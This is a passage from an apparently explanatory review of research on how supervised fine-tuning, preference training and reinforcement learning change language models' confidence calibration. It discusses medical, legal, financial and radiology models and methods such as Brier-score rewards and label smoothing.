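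They also found that RLHF did little further harm to the calibration of a model that had already been through SFT on Alpaca, which seems to weaken the case that preference training causes miscalibration. But they ran RLHF with LoRA, which had also limited the damage from SFT.

Repetition isn't the only problem. Even a model that has seen each example once may face test questions that look nothing like its training data. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, borrow a theorem that limits how large the error on unfamiliar questions can be:

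$$\text{error on new questions} \;\le\; \text{error on training data} + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} + \Delta + \text{sampling error}$$

Here, "error" is the average squared distance from an ideally calibrated model. $d$ is the number of internal features the model uses, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is small when some of those features nearly duplicate others. $\Delta$ is the error that remains even with the best single model of both kinds of question. Sampling error shrinks as the training set grows.

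SFT directly reduces only the first term. A small specialist dataset makes the last term large, and earlier research suggests that fine-tuning makes a model's features less varied, which lowers $\sigma_{\min}$ and raises the second term. However, the theorem gives only an upper limit, so it allows calibration to get worse after SFT but doesn't prove that it will. It also assumes that pairs of features follow a normal distribution.

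In a follow-up study across languages, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of three base models before and after fine-tuning them on general instruction data, with no preference training. They used two sets of exam questions, GlobalMMLU in 42 languages and the harder MMLU-ProX in 29.

| Model | SFT data | GlobalMMLU accuracy | GlobalMMLU ECE | MMLU-ProX accuracy | MMLU-ProX ECE |
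|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 32.6% | 0.051 | 13.7% | 0.040 |
| Gemma 2 2B | OpenHermes | 37.2% | 0.317 | 25.3% | 0.171 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Tulu 3 | 35.9% | 0.185 | 22.3% | 0.100 |
| Mistral 7B | none | 35.4% | 0.041 | 23.8% | 0.150 |
| Mistral 7B | OpenHermes | 37.2% | 0.053 | 27.5% | 0.132 |
| Mistral 7B | Tulu 3 | 39.1% | 0.066 | 31.2% | 0.129 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 43.1% | 0.023 | 19.2% | 0.143 |
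| Llama 3.1 8B | OpenHermes | 43.9% | 0.071 | 25.9% | 0.159 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu 3 | 44.0% | 0.073 | 29.6% | 0.163 |

ECE rose in ten of the twelve comparisons, so SFT can make a model overconfident even without preference training. The size of the increase depended heavily on the model and the data. For Gemma on GlobalMMLU, training on OpenHermes raised ECE about twice as much as training on Tulu 3. In the two exceptions, both Mistral on MMLU-ProX, accuracy improved and ECE fell slightly.

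The mismatch between confidence and accuracy is clearest in Yoruba, which was absent from the tuning data. The model's confidence on Yoruba questions rose while its accuracy stayed the same. A medical model could plausibly become overconfident in the same way on parts of medicine that its training set leaves out.

A calibration correction can also fail when it is applied to a different kind of question from the one used to fit it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on medical questions with written answers and chose a temperature using more questions of that kind. When they applied that temperature to the multiple-choice science exam, ECE rose from 0.069 to 0.586. The switch from written answers to multiple choice probably accounts for much of the increase, but a hospital that uses one model for several jobs would face the same difficulty.

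### When confidence stops tracking quality

Overconfidence matters less if a model is still more confident in its better answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests whether this remains true after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The researchers fine-tuned six models on English-to-Afrikaans translation, reading comprehension and school arithmetic, and calculated twelve confidence scores for each model on each task. Some of the scores used token probabilities, and others compared repeated answers.

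They judged each score by its prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). This involves discarding the least confident answers first and tracking how the average quality of the rest improves:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{score}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

Each AUC is the area under the resulting curve, and the oracle discards answers in order of their true quality. A PRR of 1 means the ordering is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than discarding at random. The researchers call this calibration, but it measures discrimination.

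SFT lowered PRR in 112 of the 216 combinations (statistically significant in 43) and raised it in 104 (significant in 47). The researchers conclude that SFT changes these scores substantially and that nobody can predict from the model beforehand whether they will rise or fall.

The near-even split is less informative than it looks. Two of the twelve scores are average token probability and average token entropy, which is high when the model is unsure. They measure almost the same thing in opposite directions, and their reported changes are almost exact opposites. For BART, a small model, the changes on reading comprehension are +0.626 and −0.638. This would happen if the researchers had not reversed entropy before treating it as a confidence score. Several other scores move with entropy, so a single change in a model would count as an improvement on some scores and a decline on others.

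The result is clearer for average token probability alone, whose PRR improved in 13 of the 18 pairs of model and task, including all six for reading comprehension. Four of the five declines were in arithmetic. On this measure, SFT more often helped a model rank its answers by quality than hurt it. Part of the gain is trivial, since an untuned model often isn't attempting the task. Between the first and last passes over the data, only two of the declines were statistically significant.

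The study also found that SFT tended to make scores based on token probability overconfident and scores based on repeated answers underconfident. For example, when asked whether lightning ever strikes twice in the same place, the model correctly answered yes with a score of 0.39 before SFT, but answered no with a score of 0.70 afterwards. The researchers found that confidence also depended on how closely an answer resembled the training data, whatever the answer's quality, which fits the mismatch explanation.

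### A medical Llama and its general sibling

None of this shows that specialist data is worse than any other kind. For that, researchers have compared finished medical models with general ones.

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Meta's general-purpose chat model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with UltraMedical, a medical model of the same size and architecture. In one task, the models saw a medical term in a sentence from a patient's record and chose its definition from five options. In the other, they decided whether a term was jargon, which the prompt defined as terminology a layperson was unlikely to understand.

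| Task | Test questions | Chance | General model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the definition | 1,495 | 20% | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Spotting jargon | 2,990 | 50% | 58.8% | 53.1% |

The medical model did worse on both, although the two-point gap on definitions is within the margin of error. It was also more overconfident on both. Keng and Sun show this in reliability diagrams but give no ECE, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

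Of the 565 terms on which the models disagreed about jargon, the medical model was wrong on 368 and the general model on 197. The researchers measured confidence as the gap between the raw scores of the two options. On its own errors, the medical model had an average gap of 3.04, compared with 1.64 for the general model. In a choice between two options, those gaps correspond to confidences of about 95% and 84%.

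Each model's errors went almost entirely in one direction. All but one of the medical model's 368 errors were ordinary terms that it labelled as jargon, while all but one of the general model's 197 were jargon that it labelled as ordinary. So when the two disagreed, the medical model labelled the term as jargon 563 times out of 565. This looks more like a strong bias towards one answer than general overconfidence, though a model with this bias will be confidently wrong whenever the other answer is correct.

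The answer key for this task is also questionable. Keng and Sun took all the terms from a collection in which medical experts had marked words as difficult for readers with no more than a seventh-grade education. They then reclassified a term as ordinary if its medical definition closely resembled a non-medical dictionary definition. Some of the reclassified terms, such as "tablet", are plainly ordinary words. But experts had marked all of them as difficult, so the medical model may have been right about some of the terms it was counted as getting wrong. The definition task doesn't have this problem, so the overconfidence there is better evidence.

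Keng and Sun also traced the models' answers to their internal components. Mostly the same components mattered in both models, but the medical model gave more weight to a few that favoured "jargon". Adjusting these weights using separate training questions raised the medical model's accuracy at spotting jargon from 53.1% to 56.1%, but lowered the general model's by a percentage point. Medical training had apparently strengthened an existing tendency to favour "jargon", and some of that was reversible.

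It is not clear that the medical content was responsible. The developers' model card, Tsinghua C3I Lab's *Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical*, shows that the model also went through preference training, with methods such as DPO and more than 100,000 preference examples. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *UltraMedical*, describe the recipe for the preceding Llama 3 version:

1. They ran SFT on about 410,000 medical examples and 190,000 general ones, using answers written by GPT-4 Turbo.
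2. GPT-4 ranked eight answers to each of about 100,000 medical instructions. Zhang and colleagues trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, using DPO or a related method called KTO.
3. They trained a reward model on the rankings, used it to label new answers from the medical model itself, and ran more preference training on those.

UltraMedical should therefore be overconfident under either of the first two positions on preference training and specialization. Zhang and colleagues report an average accuracy on medical exams of 75.9% after SFT and 77.5% after repeated DPO. Measuring calibration after each stage would distinguish between the two explanations.

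UltraMedical wasn't trained from the general model either. Zhang and colleagues started from Meta's base models, so the two models each had their own SFT and preference training. Meta's version is also one of the better-calibrated chat models, which is why Xiao and colleagues left it out of their tests. Almost any other post-training might have looked bad beside it. Keng and Sun acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of medical fine-tuning. They tried to train a controlled version, but the results weren't good enough to use.

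UltraMedical does better than Meta's chat model on a collection of medical exams, scoring 76.8% against 71.4%, according to Tsinghua C3I Lab's model card. Exam questions made up much of its training data, but spotting jargon in patient records is a different task. The model improved on the test that resembled its training and got worse, or at least no better, on the one that didn't.

### Medical images

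*Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, reports a larger gap but makes a weaker comparison. Four models answered 1,179 questions with fixed answers and stated their confidence.

| Model | Field | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | medical | 0.443 | 0.495 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | general | 0.327 | 0.564 |
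| Molmo 7B | general | 0.277 | 0.519 |
| MedVLM-R1 | medical | 0.256 | 0.496 |

Du and colleagues compare LLaVA-Med with Molmo and suggest that supervised fine-tuning on specialist data may harm calibration. But the two models have different bases, so the difference could come from almost anything in how their developers built them. LLaVA-NeXT is a closer match for LLaVA-Med because both use a Mistral 7B language model, and comparing those two shrinks the calibration gap from about 17 points to 12. Du and colleagues also don't report accuracy, which affects ECE.

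MedVLM-R1, the other medical model, was trained with GRPO and has the lowest ECE in the table. If specialization were enough to make a model overconfident, MedVLM-R1 should have done worse than the general models. All four models in the table were overconfident, as were the general-purpose models in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026). For all four, stated confidence was not much better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so ECE mostly reflects how high each model's stated confidence tended to be.

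*Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) compares confidence with accuracy on medical facts and, unlike Du and colleagues, finds medical models better calibrated than general ones, although one medical model, Meditron 7B, was overconfident when its confidence was between 0.4 and 0.8. The general models in its charts weren't the ones the medical models were built from, so it tests the effect of medical training no better than Du and colleagues' comparison does. Comparisons between unrelated models can evidently find either group better calibrated.

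### Radiology, finance and law

Specialist models can be very well calibrated when their training closely matches the task. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) tests how well models estimate the probability that a radiology report contains an error. Its specialist models were versions of BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model that is good at classifying text. Those with at least six layers had ECEs between 0.027 and 0.033. The general models were less well calibrated, with ECEs from 0.085 for Qwen3 32B to 0.185 for Gemma 3 27B.

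A BERT classifier produces a probability for one fixed question, while a chat model has to produce it as part of a written reply, so the difference in architecture alone might explain the gap in calibration. Specialization wasn't enough to ensure good calibration, since a specialist BERT with only four layers had an ECE of 0.165. Still, the larger classifiers' results are evidence against a general rule that specialist training causes overconfidence.

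*Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) covers models that pick out names, such as those of companies, in financial documents. A simple confidence score based on the model's probabilities was hard to beat on the kind of text the model had trained on, but it lost that advantage on a different kind. This sort of shift can occur between company filings and financial news, even though anyone choosing a model would count both as finance.

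In law, the amount of specialist text used in pretraining seems to affect how useful a model's confidence is. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (2024) compares BERT-type models that predict the outcome of cases at the European Court of Human Rights, and measures how useful their confidence is for deciding which predictions to trust. Models pretrained on legal text generally did better than models that weren't. Among the legal models, though, confidence was less useful when more of the pretraining text came from that court, and the best of these models was trained on none of the court's documents.

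The researchers suspect that heavy exposure to one court's documents taught the models accidental patterns that were hard to remove with later fine-tuning. The evidence is weak at best, because it comes from only three legal models, which also differ in other ways. If the finding holds up, a law firm would get more reliable confidence estimates from a model pretrained on law in general than from one pretrained mainly on documents from the court where the firm argues its cases.

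## The case that fine-tuning can improve calibration

The specialist classifiers that checked radiology reports were well calibrated, so training on one field doesn't have to make a model overconfident. Several teams have even used fine-tuning to correct overconfidence. They argue that the effect on calibration depends on what the training rewards and when it stops.

### A light dose of domain questions

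Xiao and colleagues took four preference-trained chat models that were badly overconfident and fine-tuned each one on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA. They used a low learning rate and computed the loss only on the answer letter. They then tested the models on 2,000 other questions from the same collections and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions not used in training.

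The table compares the ECE of each original model with its ECE after temperature scaling and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Same collections: original | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning | ARC-Challenge: original | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
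| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in all eight comparisons. On the familiar datasets, ECE fell by 10 to 17 points while accuracy rose by only 1 to 4, so most of the improvement came from lower confidence. The fine-tuned models also remained about as good at chatting, with GPT-4 preferring their replies to the original models' 46% to 62% of the time.

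Temperature scaling, which fits only one number, did nearly as well in several cases. On ARC-Challenge it matched fine-tuning for Tulu and beat it for Vicuna. It also did better for all four models on the familiar collections when the researchers calculated ECE from the probabilities of every option, not just the chosen one. For Tulu, this ECE was 0.034 after temperature scaling and 0.058 after fine-tuning. The case for fine-tuning is strongest for Olmo and Mistral on ARC-Challenge, where a temperature fitted to other questions helped much less.

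Xiao and colleagues designed their "calibration-aware" method with an optional penalty for miscalibration, but they report results without it because it made little difference at this stage. Without the penalty, the method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on answer letters. The same kind of training led Llama 3 8B to assign almost 100% probability to all its answers in the experiments on science questions and pronoun puzzles.

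How overconfident a model is before fine-tuning probably explains much of the contrast. A model that is 95% confident but right 65% of the time makes many confident errors on its training questions, and cross-entropy loss penalizes those heavily. The quickest way to lower the loss is to make the model less confident. With more training, the model memorizes its training examples and becomes more confident again.

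### What happens with heavier training

The same team also tried heavier fine-tuning, with a loss that covered the text of the questions as well as the answers. When they trained without a penalty for miscalibration, accuracy on the familiar datasets rose to between 83% and 91%. ECE was between 0.088 and 0.122, which is worse than after light fine-tuning but still better than before fine-tuning. Tulu was right 90% of the time, with an average confidence of about 98%.

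To explain the difference, Xiao and colleagues divide models into two regimes. They imagine the most accurate model that has an ECE of zero and call its accuracy $a^*$. A model with accuracy $a$ below $a^*$ is in the "calibratable" regime, where a well-trained model satisfies

$$0 \le \text{ECE} \le 2(a^* - a),$$

so it can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Above $a^*$ is the "non-calibratable" regime, where ECE must be greater than zero. On this account, preference-trained models usually start below the threshold, and heavy fine-tuning pushes them over it.

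The threshold can't be a hard mathematical limit, though, because a very accurate model could have an ECE of zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, like the all-0.69 model in the earlier worked example. If there is a limit, it must come from what a particular network can learn from a particular kind of training, and the researchers leave open how to find it. The regimes reasonably describe what happened in these experiments, but a developer can't use them to decide when to stop training.

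For the heavier training, the team added the penalty back. Before each pass over the data, they sorted the training questions into bins by the model's confidence and calculated the accuracy in each bin. They used that accuracy as the target for the model's top option and added the squared distance from the targets, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the loss. The table shows the results for Tulu.

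| Weight on the penalty, $\lambda$ | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 0.088 |
| 0.4 | 84.1% | 0.154 |
| 1 | 83.4% | 0.090 |
| 1.8 | 43.7% | 0.018 |
| Penalty only | 24.8% | 0.000 |

Xiao and colleagues recommend a weight of 1 as a balance, but for Tulu it lowered accuracy by six points and did not improve ECE. The results for Olmo and Mistral were similar. Only Vicuna's ECE clearly improved, from 0.122 to 0.047, and its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. With the penalty alone, the models were almost perfectly calibrated but guessed at random among four options.

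The high accuracy is also hard to believe. Training on 3,000 questions raised Tulu's score on the familiar collections from 62% to as much as 90%. But even with the penalty at 1, where Tulu reached 83% on those collections, its score on ARC-Challenge rose only from 78% to 80%. We would expect such a difference in gains if the training set had included some of the test questions or close copies of them. If it did, we can learn little from the heavy-training results about how a model behaves on new questions.

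### Restraining confidence during domain training

Wang and colleagues tried to fine-tune a chat model on a field and repair its calibration in one step instead of two. They had found that training a model on questions it can already answer inflates its confidence, so they changed the loss on those questions alone.

Their method, CogCalib, first trains the model briefly to teach it the answer format. It then treats a training example as known if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, which is updated during training. This shortcut agreed with their slower test, which samples several answers, about 99% of the time on multiple-choice questions and about 84% of the time on questions with written answers.

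The loss for known examples included an extra term that discourages extreme confidence, while unknown examples kept the ordinary loss. One version of the term uses label smoothing, which lowers the target for the correct answer from 100% to, say, 90% and splits the rest among the alternatives.

CogCalib with label smoothing gave Llama 3 8B an ECE between 0.020 and 0.089 on five multiple-choice sets. Temperature scaling gave an ECE between 0.077 and 0.154, and ordinary fine-tuning was worse still. Accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to two points. Applying the extra term to all the examples, or to a random selection of the same size, lowered accuracy, so separating known from unknown examples seems to matter.

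Label smoothing has a weakness that these averages don't show. It keeps confidence below 100%, but the limit depends on a setting the developer chose, not on how often the model is right. After training on OpenBookQA, the model had an ECE of 0.025 on that set, where it got 86% of the answers right. On MMLU psychology questions, where ordinary fine-tuning got 73% right, the ECE was 0.148. These figures are consistent with the model being about 88% confident on both sets. Another version, which penalizes confident predictions directly, did better on psychology, with an ECE of 0.095, but worse on OpenBookQA, with 0.073. Wang and colleagues tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters.

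Supervised fine-tuning can also come after reinforcement learning. In a comparison by Xie and colleagues, using it this way calibrated a chat model much better than GRPO or DPO did. The model's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1% when they trained it on the human-written solutions in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but rose to 94.6% when they trained it on its own correct solutions to those problems.

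They then tested whether the improved confidence was useful for deciding when to look something up. The model answered trivia questions and retrieved documents only if its confidence was below a threshold. Before SFT, its confidences were so close to 0 or 1 that raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%. After SFT, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%, so a developer could use the threshold to control how often the model searched. At a threshold of 0.7, the model looked up 58% of the questions and got 95% of the benefit of looking up all of them.

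The model's choice of which questions to look up improved less. When each version looked up about a fifth of the questions, the lookups raised accuracy by 8.3 points with SFT and 7.9 points without it. The training data covered all seven benchmarks in the study, so Xie and colleagues did not show that the calibration carries over to unfamiliar tasks.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning needs a different remedy, because the usual reward depends only on whether an answer is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtracted the Brier score from the reward:

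$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected squared error is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, as the introduction to proper scoring rules showed. The expected reward is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The model controls $q$ directly, and the best choice is $q = p$, an honest report. The reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 if the model says 70%, and about 0.43 if it says 95%. An answer with a 30% chance can earn at most 0.09.

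The reward for correctness is essential because, with the squared error alone, a model could get a perfect score of 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. The 70% answer, reported with 70% confidence, would score −0.21 on average.

Log loss fails even when correct answers earn an extra point. If the model honestly reports 60% confidence in an answer with a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is $0.6 - 0.673 = -0.073$, so the deliberate wrong answer would still be better. This happens whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus for correctness would lower that threshold but never remove it, because log loss has no upper limit. The Brier score works because the squared error can't exceed 1.

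Damani and colleagues used this reward to train the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of its uncertainty, and a confidence score, in that order. They compared this model with one trained by ordinary RLVR, which they tested both alone and with a second 7-billion-parameter model that estimated whether each answer was right.

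| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The Brier reward greatly improved both calibration and discrimination, while lowering accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point. It also helped on question sets the model had not trained on, though the ECE there was still poor at 0.21. On some of those sets, the model gave several contradictory answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

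The RLVR model's token probabilities already contained some information about which of its answers were correct. On HotpotQA, they had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the 0.69 of the new model's stated confidence, so a simple correction such as Platt scaling could have repaired much of the overconfidence there. On the other six datasets, though, the token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.60, compared with 0.68 for the new model's stated confidence, so the training did more than rescale an existing signal.

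Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the extra reasoning about uncertainty. Asking the ordinary RLVR model to write the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the model trained with the Brier reward had an ECE of 0.09 and wrote replies less than half as long.

The results on maths were similar but less impressive. After training on 15,000 problems, ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for ordinary RLVR, and accuracy was almost the same. The second model achieved the same ECE and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. Damani and colleagues closed that gap by adding a short round of SFT before the reinforcement learning, using 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. But accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the SFT round and 47.8% for the base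 model. They suspect that the extra round made the model lose some of its earlier knowledge.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy when they tried the Brier reward on Qwen3-8B. Accuracy was 32.8% on AIME24, a set of competition maths problems, compared with 40.0% after ordinary RLVR, and 26.7% on a coding benchmark, compared with 32.0%. AIME24 has only 30 problems, and the average loss across five maths benchmarks was less than a percentage point when both models had to state their confidence. Still, the results on the harder tests suggest that the Brier reward can interfere with learning.

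Ma and colleagues explain this as a conflict between two gradients, the directions in which training would move the model to improve accuracy and calibration. If an overconfident model tends to be more confident in its correct solutions than in its wrong ones, training for accuracy raises its average confidence by making correct solutions more common. Training for calibration should lower that average. They prove that the two gradients point in opposing directions in this case.

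The proof appears to treat the model's accuracy as fixed when it computes the calibration gradient, even though the other gradient changes accuracy. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 40% of the time, with 90% confidence in its correct solutions and 70% in its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 78%, which is 38 points above its accuracy. If training raises its accuracy to 50% and those two confidence levels stay the same, its average confidence rises to 80%, but the gap shrinks to 30 points. Because confidence lies between 0 and 1, average confidence can never rise faster than accuracy in this way, so higher accuracy improves calibration here.

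The Brier reward could also slow learning in a simpler way. A correct answer given with confidence $q$ earns $2q - q^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$, so the benefit of being right is $2q$. That benefit is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%. The incentive to find the right answer is therefore weak on hard problems, where a well-calibrated model has low confidence. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would offset some of this effect, so the weak incentive may not explain the whole loss.

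Whatever the cause, the remedy is to train correctness and confidence separately. Ma and colleagues have the model write its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. They reward the tokens before the marker only for correctness and the tokens after it only for accurate confidence. The confidence target combines whether this particular answer was right with how many of the model's eight attempts at the problem were right.

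The table gives averages over the five maths benchmarks, using stated confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Brier reward | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Same method without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

The headline fall in ECE, from 0.435 to 0.128, is measured against the untrained model. Ordinary RLVR, at 0.372, is a fairer baseline. The Brier reward had already achieved most of the improvement over that baseline, and separating the rewards mainly improved accuracy. The new method matched but did not clearly beat the 60.4% accuracy that ordinary RLVR reached when the model didn't have to state a confidence. The last row of the table is the best evidence for separating the rewards, since removing the separation made both accuracy and calibration worse.

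The method scores confidence by absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model gets 70% of its attempts right, can't tell which ones, and the two parts of the target count equally. The target is then 85% for a correct attempt and 35% for a wrong one, and the model minimizes its expected error by always saying 85%. In theory, this should teach the model to overstate its confidence. Using the share of correct attempts alone as the target removes that incentive, but it gave an ECE of 0.209, which was worse than the combined target.

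### Teaching a model to state its confidence

A developer can also leave the model's answers alone and train only the number it attaches to them. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. They did it in three steps:

1. They measured the model's sampled confidence (the share of repeated answers that agree) on each question.
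2. They converted that share into a calibrated confidence by checking how often answers with the same level of agreement were correct.
3. They fine-tuned the model to give its most common answer together with the calibrated confidence, plus a little random noise.

After training, the model needs only one reply to give an estimate that would otherwise take many samples. The table shows results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on a mix of academic questions, school arithmetic and trivia. The last three sets in the table were not used in training.

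| Question set | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The gains on familiar kinds of question are very large, partly because calibration was so poor to begin with. An ECE of 0.75 on school arithmetic means the model got no more than about a quarter of the problems right, presumably because it had to answer without working them out. The higher AUROC reflects better confidence estimates, since accuracy barely changed.

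The gains were much smaller in medicine and law. The model's calibration and its ranking of answers both improved somewhat, but its stated confidence on law questions was still off by 20 points on average. On TruthfulQA, ECE got worse even though the ranking improved. This is consistent with the model having learned how reliable it is on one mix of questions and applying the same level of confidence to another.

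Another experiment separates the improvement in ranking from the improvement in calibration. When Steyvers and colleagues skipped the second step and trained the model to report its sampled confidence directly, AUROC was about the same, but ECE on the familiar sets was between 0.23 and 0.40. The ranking therefore came from information the model already had, as the case for recovery predicts, while the calibration came from the answer key, which is why it transfers poorly.

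The skill was also tied to the form of the question. In a second task, the model saw two questions and had to choose the one it was more likely to answer correctly. Training it to state a percentage did not improve these choices, and training it on the choices did not improve its percentages. The two tasks apparently don't draw on the same estimate, though one would expect them to.

Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks at once lowered its ECE to 0.15 on both the medical and legal questions and raised its AUROC to 0.79 and 0.66, respectively. Llama's stated confidence improved in a similar way, but it was worse at comparing questions than a model trained only to compare them. A developer who needs both abilities therefore can't assume that improving one will also improve the other.

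### Calibration against discrimination in medical images

The medical work so far has used text, but Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, fine-tuned two small models that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images: Google's medical model MedGemma 4B and the general-purpose Qwen2-VL 7B.

The main part of their loss was a Brier score that compared the model's stated confidence with the share of ten sampled answers that were right. They also showed the model each question with the image blacked out, and with the wrong options replaced. They trained its confidence to fall or rise as much as its accuracy did under these changes. A third term pulled confidence toward 50% to prevent extreme values, and a KL penalty kept the answers close to those of the original model.

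The table shows the results for MedGemma, which trained only on questions from OmniMedVQA.

| Benchmark | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 80.5% | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.628 | 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 46.3% | 0.445 | 0.097 | 0.533 | 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.4% | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.486 | 0.514 |

On OmniMedVQA, discrimination became excellent while calibration got slightly worse. SteerConf, which combines the answers to several differently worded prompts, had the opposite result, with an ECE of only 0.050 but an AUROC of 0.693. Senoglu and colleagues attribute its low ECE to confidences that stay close to the average accuracy. Their method had the better Brier score, which measures both calibration and discrimination, at 0.111 against SteerConf's 0.196 (lower is better).

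Removing the method's term that compares the altered images and options led to a similar trade-off. ECE on OmniMedVQA improved by about a tenth, but AUROC fell by a fifth.

The pull toward 50% probably explains the poor ECE. For MedGemma it had four times the weight of the Brier term. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, those two terms alone are smallest at

$$q = 0.2\,p + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4 + 0.2\,p,$$

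so even an answer that is certain to be right gets a confidence of only 60%. The comparison term loosens this, but the model was probably underconfident on OmniMedVQA, where it was right 80% of the time. This problem is easy to fix. Since the ranking is so good, Platt scaling with some labelled questions could correct the numbers, while no rescaling of that kind could raise SteerConf's AUROC.

The KL penalty was also necessary. Without it, MedGemma's accuracy fell by 15 points on PMC-VQA and 11 on MedXpertQA. Training a model's confidence can evidently make its answers less accurate unless something limits how much they change.

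The training helped least on MedXpertQA, the hardest of the three benchmarks. MedGemma's ECE there fell from 0.656 to 0.184, but its AUROC stayed close to chance, as did Qwen2-VL's. None of the other methods tested did meaningfully better. The model became less confident about specialist questions in general, but a doctor still couldn't use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

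## Is specialization or question difficulty to blame on expert questions?

MedGemma had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.656 on MedXpertQA before Senoglu and colleagues trained it to report its confidence. Its medical training may have caused this, but the questions are also so hard that it got most of them wrong. A model that stays confident on hard questions will look overconfident on expert questions even without training in the field.

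Suppose a general model and a medical model both report 90% confidence in every answer, whether the question is easy or hard. The table shows how often each model is right and by how many percentage points its confidence exceeds its accuracy.

| Questions | General model: accuracy | Overconfidence | Medical model: accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday facts | 88% | 2 | 84% | 6 |
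| Medical licensing exam | 70% | 20 | 76% | 14 |
| Specialist medicine | 40% | 50 | 48% | 42 |

On the same specialist questions, the medical model is 8 points less overconfident than the general model, but only because it answers more of them correctly. Comparing the medical model on specialist questions with the general model on everyday facts gives overconfidence of 42 points against 2, which could wrongly suggest that medical training made calibration worse, because the questions differ as well as the models.

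A calibrated model's confidence would fall with its accuracy, so question difficulty doesn't justify either model's miscalibration. The dispute is over whether specialist training makes models worse at lowering their confidence when questions are harder.

### General models on medical questions

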